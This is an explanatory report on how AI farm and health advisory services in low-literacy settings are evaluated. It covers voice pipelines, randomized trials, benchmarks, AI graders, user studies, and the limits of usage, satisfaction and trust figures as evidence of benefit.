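# Measuring whether AI advice serves farmers and patients in low-literacy settings

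## Who gets the advice, how it reaches them and how trials test it

AI advisory services answer practical questions for people who have few experts to ask. Farmers want to know when to plant, which pest is eating the leaves and how much of a chemical to spray. Health questions cover pregnancy, infant feeding, and diagnosis and treatment in small clinics. Governments, charities and companies now offer these services to millions of people in India, Kenya and other low- and middle-income countries. Many of these people live in low-literacy settings, meaning places where many users read with difficulty or cannot check advice against another source.

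Advice can be correct without leaving farmers or patients better off. A farmer may never hear it, may misunderstand it, may lack the money to act on it, or may act on it and still lose the crop to a flood.

### The people who depend on it

Most of the world's more than 570 million farms are family farms of under two hectares, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). Agricultural extension, the usually public service that advises farmers, has too few staff to reach most of them. Kenya's government has put the ratio at one extension agent for every 1,000 farmers. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports other estimates of up to 4,000 farmers per agent, compared with a recommended 400.

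In the Indian state of Odisha, about 4,900 extension staff served more than eight million farmers when Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied rice growers there for *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*. Only a quarter of the growers had sought information from a government agent. Most relied on other farmers and on agrodealers, the traders who sell seed and pesticide. Average profit from a main season of rice was between $113 and $137, so a wasted purchase of chemicals is a serious loss. The term "low-literacy" describes a place and not every person in it, and most of these farmers could read. But about six in ten mainly used a basic phone, and only 40% had a phone that nobody else used.

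Pregnant women and new mothers are the second large audience. *Development of a Phone Survey Tool to Measure Respectful Maternity Care* reports that in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, an estimated 59% of women could read, compared with 82% of men, and 29% of women had access to a mobile phone. Only 36% of pregnant women there had the four recommended check-ups in 2015.

In small clinics, a health worker often consults the AI and the patient has no contact with it. In Kenya that worker is usually a clinical officer, with three years of academic training and a one-year internship (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Nigeria's community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma, mainly in outreach and basic care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) notes that they may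 in practice be the main provider in rural public clinics. Such workers are better placed than their patients to question the AI, though perhaps not by much. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of community health workers in rural India, cites earlier research in which these workers often took AI output to be infallible.

### The services

The oldest kind is the recorded voice message. *Another voice in the crowd* describes Kilkari, the Indian government's service for mothers, which makes a weekly call of about a minute and a half. The messages are voiced by a fictional Dr Anita and timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Ama Krushi, the Odisha service that Cole and colleagues studied, adds a hotline where farmers record a question and hear an agronomist's recorded reply within a few days. The service cost 37 US cents per farmer per year when it had 2.7 million users.

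PROMPTS, a service run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, texts pregnant women and new mothers appointment reminders and descriptions of danger signs. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* reports that in 2020 most PROMPTS users had phones without internet access, so text messages suited them.

AI chatbots generate a new answer to each question, by voice or text. Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* that FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, has answered millions of questions for hundreds of thousands of farmers. India launched a national service, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026. According to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), it began in Hindi and English and also serves callers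 without a smartphone.

Clinical assistants advise the health worker. AI Consult, used at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The Nigerian system that Abaluck and colleagues tested gives a "second opinion" on a care plan the worker has already drafted. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI to 1,000 African primary-care clinics and the communities around them by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*).

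Recorded calls and text messages are relevant here even when no AI writes them, because they reach the same kinds of people over the same phones and researchers have had years to run trials on them. Collis and colleagues describe five farm chatbots for which rigorous tests of the effect on yields and livelihoods were still the next step in January 2026.

### How a voice chatbot produces an answer

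Collis and colleagues follow one question through a typical system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls the service and asks in Swahili when to plant. She hears a reply five to eight seconds later. Several programs help produce that reply, and any one of them can spoil it.

1. Speech recognition turns her recording into text. Field recordings carry tractors, radios and relatives, and about one FarmerChat clip in five has more than one speaker. Singh and colleagues list the Hindi words that software most often confuses: "seed" turns into "in-between", and the word for medicine or pesticide turns into "claim". With one commercial model, the farmer's point vanished from 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest, as judged by a language model. Some systems do far worse. Open-source models had error rates of 50% or more on Telugu speech in the field, according to Babu and Ramadugo,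 in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*.

2. Machine translation puts the text into English, because most of these systems do their main work in English. Errors from the first step grow here. One Hindi speaker's "mushroom" came out of transcription as a similar-sounding word, which the translator then rendered as "mosquitoes". Spelling variants of the word for paddy have come out as "money".

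3. Retrieval finds relevant passages in a library of manuals and official guidelines that staff have chosen, and may add a weather forecast or soil data. The library can be out of date or lack the farmer's crop, and the search can return the wrong passage.

4. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, writes a reply from those passages. It can still add something that no passage supports. Babu and Ramadugo describe early versions of a Telugu voice agent that gave wrong dosages or skipped the clarifying question an agronomist would have asked. Restricting a model to vetted sources reduces this risk, but Collis and colleagues warn that it is not a complete safeguard.

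5. The system translates the reply back into Swahili and a speech program reads it aloud. Translation gets a second chance to go wrong. Replies by telephone also have to be short, so a condition or a warning may drop out.

None of these failures is obvious to the user. A language model writes fluently about whatever text it receives, and FarmerChat's live system, as Singh and colleagues describe it, had no step to check whether a transcript made sense. A confident reader might spot "mosquitoes" in the transcript on the screen, but someone who cannot read has only the spoken reply to judge by.

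Clinical assistants do not rely on speech input, but the model's only information about the patient is what the health worker typed. If the worker did not ask about a symptom, the advice will not account for it.

### From access to income or health

Advice helps only if a person can access the service, uses it, understands the recommendation and acts on it, and if that action then raises income or improves health. People drop out at every step. *Assessing exposure to Kilkari* found from call records that, on average, people answered half of the service's calls at the first attempt, and that they heard at least half of the content in about 48% of the calls they picked up. Collis and colleagues report that, in a survey of more than 800 users of the farm chatbots, less-educated farmers were more likely to find the information hard to understand. Half of the users who had not applied the advice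 blamed missing supplies or lack of money.

The early links in the chain are easy to observe because the phone system logs them. Evaluators therefore often use an early result, such as usage, as a proxy measure, meaning a sign of the benefit they care about. An early result is a reliable proxy only if it has been shown to predict the final one. Each later section covers one link in the chain or one way it can break.

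### What a randomized trial measures

A randomized trial uses chance to decide who is offered a service. For example, a lottery might pick 1,000 of 2,000 maize farmers to be offered a new voice service that recommends an improved seed, while the other 1,000 go without it for a season. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average in land, schooling, savings and everything else, including things nobody measured. Later differences between them come from the service or from chance.

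By the end of planting, 300 farmers in the first group and 250 in the second have sown the seed. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in sowing rates between all farmers offered the service and all those not offered it, whether or not they used it. Here it is 30% minus 25%, or 5 percentage points. A ministry deciding whether to launch the service needs this number because it can offer advice but cannot make farmers use it.

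Now suppose that only 400 of the 1,000 farmers with the offer ever called. Of these callers, 180 (45%) sowed the seed, compared with 120 (20%) of the 600 who never called. Comparing users with non-users gives a gain of 25 points, which is far too high. If the offer changed nothing for farmers who never called, all 50 extra sowings happened among the 400 callers, so the service raised their rate by 12.5 points. Without the service, 130 callers (32.5%) would still have sown the seed, which is 12.5 points above the rate for non-callers, perhaps because callers had more money or a seed shop nearby.

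Published evaluations make this comparison. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* compared women enrolled in PROMPTS with women who were not. *Implementing health communication tools at scale* compared mothers in Bihar, India, who reported hearing a set of audio messages with mothers who did not, adjusting for religion, caste and schooling. Adjustment accounts only for the differences researchers measured. Memory can also bias the Bihar comparison, because a woman with a good memory is more likely to report both the messages and the health topics they covered.

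Chance can still affect the result of a randomized trial, and a confidence interval shows by how much. For the seed trial, the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means the trial cannot rule out that the service had no effect, but it does not show that the service failed. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, for example, the Kilkari trial's estimate for exclusive breastfeeding was compatible with anything from a 12% relative fall to a 23% rise.

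When a trial randomly selects farmers within a village to be offered advice, they may share it with neighbours in the comparison group. That group then improves too, and the measured effect shrinks. Researchers can instead randomly assign whole villages. The *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* used this kind of group assignment in a trial covering 40 health facilities. Korom and colleagues assigned individual clinicians, giving half of those in each clinic access to AI Consult, so that no clinician had to switch it on for one patient and off for the next.

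Assigning groups instead of individuals reduces precision, because people in one village resemble each other. With m people per village and a share ρ of all the variation lying between villages, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 2,000 maize farmers are in 40 villages of 50 and ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 3.45 and the effective sample size is about 580. The interval for the same 5-point effect then runs from −2.3 to 12.3.

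Trials report effects in several units. Health studies often use the odds ratio, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the seed trial the odds are 300/700 with the offer and 250/750 without it, a ratio of 1.29. The share of farmers sowing the seed rose by a fifth, though the ratio is easily misread as "29% more likely". For outcomes without a natural unit, such as a knowledge score, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That is a small effect, but it may be worth having at 37 cents per person.

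Profit is harder to study than any of these because it varies so much. Suppose the maize farmers earn $120 on average, with a standard deviation of $200, and the service truly adds $10, which is an 8% increase but only 0.05 standard deviations. A trial with 1,000 individually assigned farmers in each group would have about a 20% chance of detecting that gain. This chance is called the trial's statistical power. Raising it to the customary 80% would take about 6,300 farmers per group.

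Cole and colleagues faced this problem in Odisha. They recruited 13,675 farmers, a sample meant to be large enough to detect a 3% rise in yield using satellite images, and surveyed 5,204 of them about their knowledge and practices. They calculated that measuring profit precisely would have required a survey about ten times larger.

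## Accurate answers and what users take from them

An answer is accurate if it is correct, and complete enough to act on, for the question as the system received it. An accurate answer does not guarantee the user's success, which depends on whether she comes away with the right idea of what is wrong and what to do. For example, a farmer who asks why his maize is turning yellow may get a sound explanation of nitrogen shortage when the real cause is a waterlogged field, which he did not mention. An expert who saw only the question would rate the answer highly, but the fertilizer the farmer then buys will not solve his problem.

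Accuracy is much the cheaper of the two to measure, because it needs only questions, answers and someone to mark them.

### Marking against an answer key

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, called a benchmark. MedQA, the best known in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, so a program can mark the answers instantly.

Farming is harder to test this way. Collis and colleagues worked with agronomists in Kenya and India on 114 questions with reference answers, and found it difficult to write non-trivial questions with a single right answer. The right fertilizer dose, for example, depends on what grew on the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied and which products she can find and afford. The agronomists also rated several models' replies so highly that there were no statistically significant differences between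 them, so the test is little use for choosing a model.

A test can avoid this problem by asking only about what an official document states. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) introduces nearly 86,000 Bengali test items, most of them from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. A reply about treatment counts as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the source. The best model got 44% right from memory and only 54% when given the exact passage, so a better document search would not have fixed most of the errors. The models were small or cheap by current standards, and exact matching is strict.

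Reza and colleagues also gathered 1,000 real farmers' questions, 300 of them in field interviews. The questions were short, colloquial and often missing details. The best model scored 0.22 out of 1 on them, but this score is hard to interpret because it is based on the words a reply shares with a passage from a manual. A correct reply in plain language can therefore score badly, and the researchers did not check how often that happened.

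Digital Green, FarmerChat's developer, grades replies on content, not wording. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) splits each expert-approved answer into single facts, such as one dose of urea on one date. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the reply, and precision is the share of the reply's facts that match the expert's. On questions from Bihar, GPT-4o Mini had a precision of 64% but a recall of only 26%, so it left out about three-quarters of the experts' facts. Further training on expert-approved facts raised recall to 50% but lowered precision to 53%. Agronomists who compared the two versions blind preferred the retrained one in 203 of 308 cases.

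Precision or recall alone can mislead. Llama 3 8B reached 94% precision by producing very few facts, and its recall was only 13%. Scores also depend on the reference used to check the facts. A general-purpose method that checks against Wikipedia scored the retrained GPT-4o Mini slightly below the original, probably because Wikipedia has little information on urea schedules in Bihar.

### Marking by doctors and by other models

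Answers to open-ended health questions need a judge. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, as did five language models. Six senior doctors then gave the answers to about 500 of the questions a score from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, likelihood of harm and grasp of the local context.

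All five models outscored the local clinicians. The two best, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.49 and 4.48, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. When the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda, one model produced unusable text. The other four lost an average of 0.15 points but still outscored the clinicians. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reaches a similarly favourable conclusion from Kenyan cases.

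But the Rwandan questions were unusually good. The researchers had trained the health workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history. Nurses then threw out 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were incomplete, inaudible or badly structured, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. The 0.15 points therefore measure the loss from using Kinyarwanda when the question is complete and the transcript is correct, neither of which a live voice service can count on.

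The doctors also seemed to like long answers. The general practitioners' brief replies scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for avoiding omissions. A health worker treating a sick child might prefer the brief reply.

Marking of this kind costs $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. Developers therefore want AI models to do the marking, which costs about 12 cents an answer with the most expensive grader. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI graders on the Rwandan answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reliably came within 0.2 points of the doctors' marks on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. Gemini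 also favoured longer answers more than the doctors did. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher mark rose 3.4-fold with Gemini and 1.2-fold with the doctors. Almost none of the AI graders flagged any demographic bias in roughly 3,000 answers, although the doctors did. Most of the AI graders' marks were further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda.

The doctors are themselves an unreliable standard, since agreement between pairs of them averaged 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI graders have also done far better elsewhere. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched doctors on every criterion in OpenAI's HealthBench, where doctors had written narrow yes-or-no criteria for each case, such as whether a reply gives the dose. AI graders may be good at checking for a named fact but poor at rating a general quality such as bias. In farming,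 Collis and colleagues found that an AI grader's average marks were close to the agronomists', but that the two sets of marks correlated only weakly to moderately. A grader like this is good enough to screen out a bad model, but not to choose between two good ones.

### The same models in the hands of the public

Unlike these tests, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied people trying to use the answers.

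Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, including a sudden severe headache, gallstones and a common cold. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions a person in each situation should consider.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. This gave 600 responses per group. A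 response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The paper's abstract understates this difference, describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group".

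The drop from 95% to under 35% in identifying the condition probably overstates the practical damage. A patient mainly needs to get to the right place, and someone with a terrible headache can rush to hospital without being able to name a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The models were mediocre at choosing a course of action even alone, and users did about 12 points worse than the models, compared with about 60 points worse at identifying the condition. The comparison with the control group is more worrying for a health ministry, because none of the three chatbots measurably improved users' answers to either question.

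### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often each model had mentioned a relevant condition at all.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The gap between the columns arose largely because users left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those conversations the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain. Even a small omission could change the advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one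 added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor would ask for relevant facts that a patient leaves out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. A chatbot that relies on users to volunteer the facts loses most of the benefit of taking a history.

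Accuracy fell further after the model replied. Across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final responses, so more than half of the 60-point drop happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models usually suggested other conditions too, averaging 2.21 per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. They had little except tone to guide their choice, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

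Some users understand a correct answer but reject it. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, some participants saw no value in a consultation without a prescription, so they dismissed a chatbot that advised against medicines.

### Exams and simulated patients as warning signs

Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark, but their scores on a condition had little relation to how well users did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

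Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how people would do. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the human results. They were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When human results are plotted against simulated ones, a slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and close to zero or slightly negative for conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they rule out a close relationship, though not a weak one.

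Simulated users are probably too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators were too cooperative and less ambiguous than real users, so the AI succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the AI completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, the simulation underestimated the AI's success. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap between simulated and real success was 13 points for speakers of standard American English, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians and 19 for Indians. All participants considered themselves proficient in English, so simulators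 may be even less accurate for callers who cannot read and who speak a language with little training data.

### From British volunteers to low-literacy users

Bean's participants typed in English, had internet access and were only pretending to be ill. The finding that chatbot users did no better than the control group clearly does not carry over to the rice growers in Odisha, because it depends on what help the control group had. British adults have a free and reliable health website, while the rice growers mostly had each other and the pesticide dealer. A chatbot might still be better than those sources even if half its value were lost in conversation.

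The losses between model and user very likely also occur in low-literacy settings, which add new ones. A caller cannot reread a spoken reply, and *AI Health Literacy* cites research in which people understood written and spoken health information about equally well at first but remembered more of what they had read. Collis and colleagues report a survey of farm chatbot users in which a third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, even though 30% of the sample had a university degree or similar, a far higher share than among smallholders in general. The same project produced good speech recognition for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, but translation then garbled much of the meaning, possibly because the programs handled accent marks differently. Benchmarks that use typed English do not measure any of these problems. Patients and health workers in Beijing who helped design *A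 community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* also reported trouble starting a conversation and correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

Medical training makes a large difference to what users gain from a model. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a randomized trial with 249 physicians, access to GPT-4o raised scores on written cases by 7% in the Netherlands, 11% in Indonesia and 18% in Kenya. GPT-4o was also one of the models that did not help Bean's participants. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The physicians and students worked from written cases, so they did not have to get the facts from a patient, and their training helped them reject bad suggestions. These results support sending advice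 through health workers, though a community health worker with little clinical training may be closer to Bean's volunteers than to a physician.

The three models in Bean's study are now obsolete. On their own, they chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so better models should help with that. They already named conditions correctly 95% of the time, which leaves newer models little room to improve. Gains in naming conditions have to come from the conversation, through better questions and a single clear recommendation.

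Some newer evidence is encouraging. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 adults in the United States, compared a plain chatbot with two versions that guided people step by step in preparing for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better fitted to the patient, and users of the guided versions more often felt prepared, although this doesn't show that they understood correctly. The way symptoms are described can also still affect the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health gave different, mostly less urgent, advice in borderline cases when family or friends played down the symptoms.

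Evidence from low-literacy users is thin. *Access before literacy* discusses a review of research on how people seek health information from AI. The review's only study from an African country recruited Nigerian university students online. *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models for Assisting Community Healthcare* describes a follow-up in Rwanda in which a model analyses recorded conversations between health workers and patients. This avoids the polished questions, but the study does not intervene in care, so it cannot show what health workers would do with the advice.

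Bean and colleagues want developers to test with real users before any public release. For a voice service, that would mean letting people call in their own language on their own phones, asking them afterwards what they plan to do, and scoring that plan instead of the service's answer.

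## Usage, satisfaction and trust as evidence

Once a service is live, its operator learns at almost no extra cost how many people use it, what they ask and whether they come back. Phone surveys can also measure how satisfied users are and how much they trust the advice. Unlike accuracy tests, these figures come from people using the service for their own problems. Much of the published case for AI farm advice relies on these figures.

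### What each figure can establish

Reach is the number of people who have used a service at least once. Low reach is a bad sign because a service that nobody uses cannot help anyone, but high reach is harder to interpret, partly because operators count different things. iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025) reports that the non-profit's WhatsApp fertilizer adviser has covered more than 250,000 plots, while Farmer's Weekly's *Artificial intelligence in practice in Kenya* gives the same figure for farmers, though one farmer may have several plots. Muraga's *How Virtual Agronomist (VA) is Shaping a New Era of Coffee Production* reports that trained "lead farmers" also run the tool for neighbours without smartphones. One phone may therefore serve many people.

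A total is also hard to interpret without the number of people who could have used the service. For *Digital Farmer Services in Nigeria* (2025), the survey company 60 Decibels measured the share of farmers who use such services by working with official survey teams, who interviewed 1,374 farmers across the country. Two in five had used some digital farming service at least once during the 2023–24 main season.

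The number of questions people ask a chatbot shows how much they use it, but not whether its answers help them. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, an Indian government chatbot has "resolved" 8.2 million queries about farm benefits. That count could include farmers whose payments never arrived, because a log can confirm only that the chatbot replied.

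Return visits are more informative, because someone who has tried the service has chosen it again. A fall in use is worth investigating, but it does not always mean the service is failing, since a rice grower has little to ask after the harvest. In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), workers on farms with soil sensors stopped using a dashboard of readings that one of them called "random numbers", but kept using a WhatsApp chatbot that turned the readings into advice. One farm used the chatbot more after its early recommendations proved accurate.

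The usual measure of satisfaction is the net promoter score. Users rate how likely they are to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10, and then:

net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

The score runs from −100 to 100. In Kenya, 67% of FarmerChat users gave a 9 or 10 and 4% gave 6 or less, for a score of 63. A service with 80% in the top group and 17% in the bottom group would also score 63, even though four times as large a share of its users were unhappy.

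Stated trust suggests that people may be willing to follow advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good. In an experiment with cotton growers in Gujarat, India, Precision Development, a nonprofit that runs phone services for farmers, gave them all a card with fertilizer recommendations for their soil and gave some an audio, video or in-person explanation as well. The explanations raised comprehension by 36 to 50 percentage points and also raised trust, although the recommendations were the same. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that in early user testing of FarmerChat, trust rose when advice agreed with farmers' experience and with what other advisers told them. Farmers may therefore be less inclined to trust advice that corrects a bad habit.

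Willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for a service, is a stricter test than praise, at least when real money changes hands. *Try before you buy* combined a randomized trial in Nigeria with a choice experiment, in which people choose between options at different prices. Farmers in the control group would pay about $1 to $2 a year for tailored advice. Those who had received two years of free advice would pay 19% to 85% more, which still did not cover the cost of delivery. The increase suggests experience persuaded farmers the advice was worth something. But a poor farmer may value advice highly and have no cash to spare, and people also pay for things that do not work.

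### From use to benefit

The argument that a popular service must be helping people relies on several premises:

1. People return because the advice helped. They may instead return because the chatbot is pleasant, a particular risk with systems trained to please, or because the problem persists. A farmer whose first spray fails will ask again, and the log will record two sessions instead of one.

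2. Users can tell whether the advice helped. They know whether a reply was quick and clear, but a harvest comes once a season and also depends on rain, pests and seed. Muraga describes a Kenyan coffee farmer who became convinced when her berries looked healthier than in earlier seasons, before she had harvested any. Better weather could have had the same effect.

3. The users who remain are typical of everyone who tried the service. Suppose 100 farmers try a chatbot and 60 give up on it. If 36 of the other 40 are happy, a survey of current users will report 90% satisfaction, although the chatbot pleased only 36% of those who tried it.

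4. People tell interviewers what they think. Some will be polite, and some will hope that praise keeps a free service running.

5. Users would have done worse without the service. A neighbour might have given the same advice, or the year might have been good anyway. Testing this premise takes a comparison group.

Usage and satisfaction do not always show whether advice helps. Farmers in Gujarat made heavy use of Avaaj Otalo, a voice service, but its trial detected no gain in profit. Satisfaction can also stay the same when care improves. In Nairobi, patients were equally satisfied with and without AI Consult, although clinicians made fewer errors with it. The Nigerian health workers' satisfaction with their AI assistant is not evidence about their patients' health.

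Developers still readily make this inference. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 Ghanaian farmers about a crop adviser whose answers an extension officer checks. Most estimated that it had saved most of their crop, which required them to guess what they would have lost without it. The paper concludes from these estimates that the system has "a direct positive impact on farmers' livelihoods".

### Two surveys of AI farm advisers

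In June 2025, 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of five AI farm advisers in Kenya and Bihar. Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of about 60. The survey company's benchmarks for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Users who would not recommend a service mostly complained of incomplete or irrelevant information.

So these users liked their AI advisers more than users of other digital services liked theirs, perhaps partly because they were better educated than most smallholders. Rigorous tests of yields and livelihoods were still to come, but *From hotline to harvest*, the project's page on the German development ministry site BMZ Digital.Global, already lists "better harvests, higher yields, healthier plants and better income".

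The second survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), covered FarmerChat alone. In July and August 2025, interviewers phoned 450 Kenyan users picked at random from 7,131 contacts that Digital Green had supplied. Of these users, 96% said FarmerChat had improved their farming, and 78% said the advice had given them a "much better" season. 60 Decibels' summary, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, adds that 99% found the advice trustworthy.

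The survey checked farmers' accounts against the chat logs, which is its best feature. Digital Green supplied each user's last three questions and FarmerChat's replies. Interviewers reminded farmers of a question, asked whether they remembered it, and asked what they had done as a result. The interviewers could not see the replies, so they could not prompt farmers with the right answer. Analysts later compared the actions farmers described with the advice they had received.

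Of the 450 farmers, 96% remembered at least one question and two-thirds said they had acted on a reply. The analysts compared the actions of 282 farmers with the advice and found a complete match for 39%, a partial match for 41% and no match for 20%. So about half of all 450 farmers described doing at least part of what FarmerChat recommended, and about a quarter described doing all of it.

Comparing what people say they did with the advice they received is much better than asking whether they followed it, because a fifth of those who said they had acted on the advice described doing something else. But a match does not show that the advice caused the action. One farmer asked whether to spray his vegetables in the morning or the evening. The reply explained the merits of both, and he sprayed in the morning, as he might have done anyway. Another asked how many meals a dairy cow needs, and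 FarmerChat recommended two or three balanced meals a day. The farmer reported raising the daily feed from 50 to 70 kilos and getting 22 litres of milk instead of 18. The extra milk may be real, but the printed reply does not mention extra feed, and nobody reports what the feed cost.

Some of the opinions seem to depend little on whether farmers used the advice. Among farmers who had applied none of it, 79% said FarmerChat had made them much more confident in their decisions, compared with 85% of those who had applied all of it. The net promoter score was higher among women than men (75 against 57), although a smaller share of women found all the information easy to understand (58% against 66%). Many women had come to FarmerChat through in-person training, which 60 Decibels suggests may explain part of their satisfaction. People new to this kind of service reported fewer problems, perhaps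 because they had nothing to compare it with.

60 Decibels also classed 61% of the farmers as "meaningful users", compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27%. A meaningful user rates the service 9 or 10, says it met most or all of their needs, and credits it with a much better season. The company calls this measure a predictive indicator of impact, but all three criteria rely on the farmer's opinion.

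The survey is also weak evidence about low-literacy users, because half of the farmers had a university, polytechnic or higher education and only 1% had no schooling. The response rate was 19%. The reported margin of error, about 4 points, accounts for chance in sampling but not for differences between respondents and non-respondents. If a third of the non-respondents would have given a 9 or 10, the true share would be about 40% instead of 67%. However, many of them may have missed the call, so their opinions could be just as favourable.

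Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. A World Bank (2026) report on AI in farming states that 70% of farmers "take action based on FarmerChat recommendations" and calls the early evidence compelling. In the 60 Decibels survey, 70% of farmers told an interviewer they had applied some advice in the past 30 days.

### A profit gain of "up to 4.7 times"

The same World Bank report says that Virtual Agronomist has raised yields by up to 1.9 times and profits by up to 4.7 times. For these figures it cites only a post by iSDA, the tool's developer. The World Bank article on small-scale producers repeats the profit figure but gives a yield increase of 1.6 times. iSDA's summary gives an average yield increase of about 50% "compared to traditional practices". None of these accounts explains whose profits were compared with whose.

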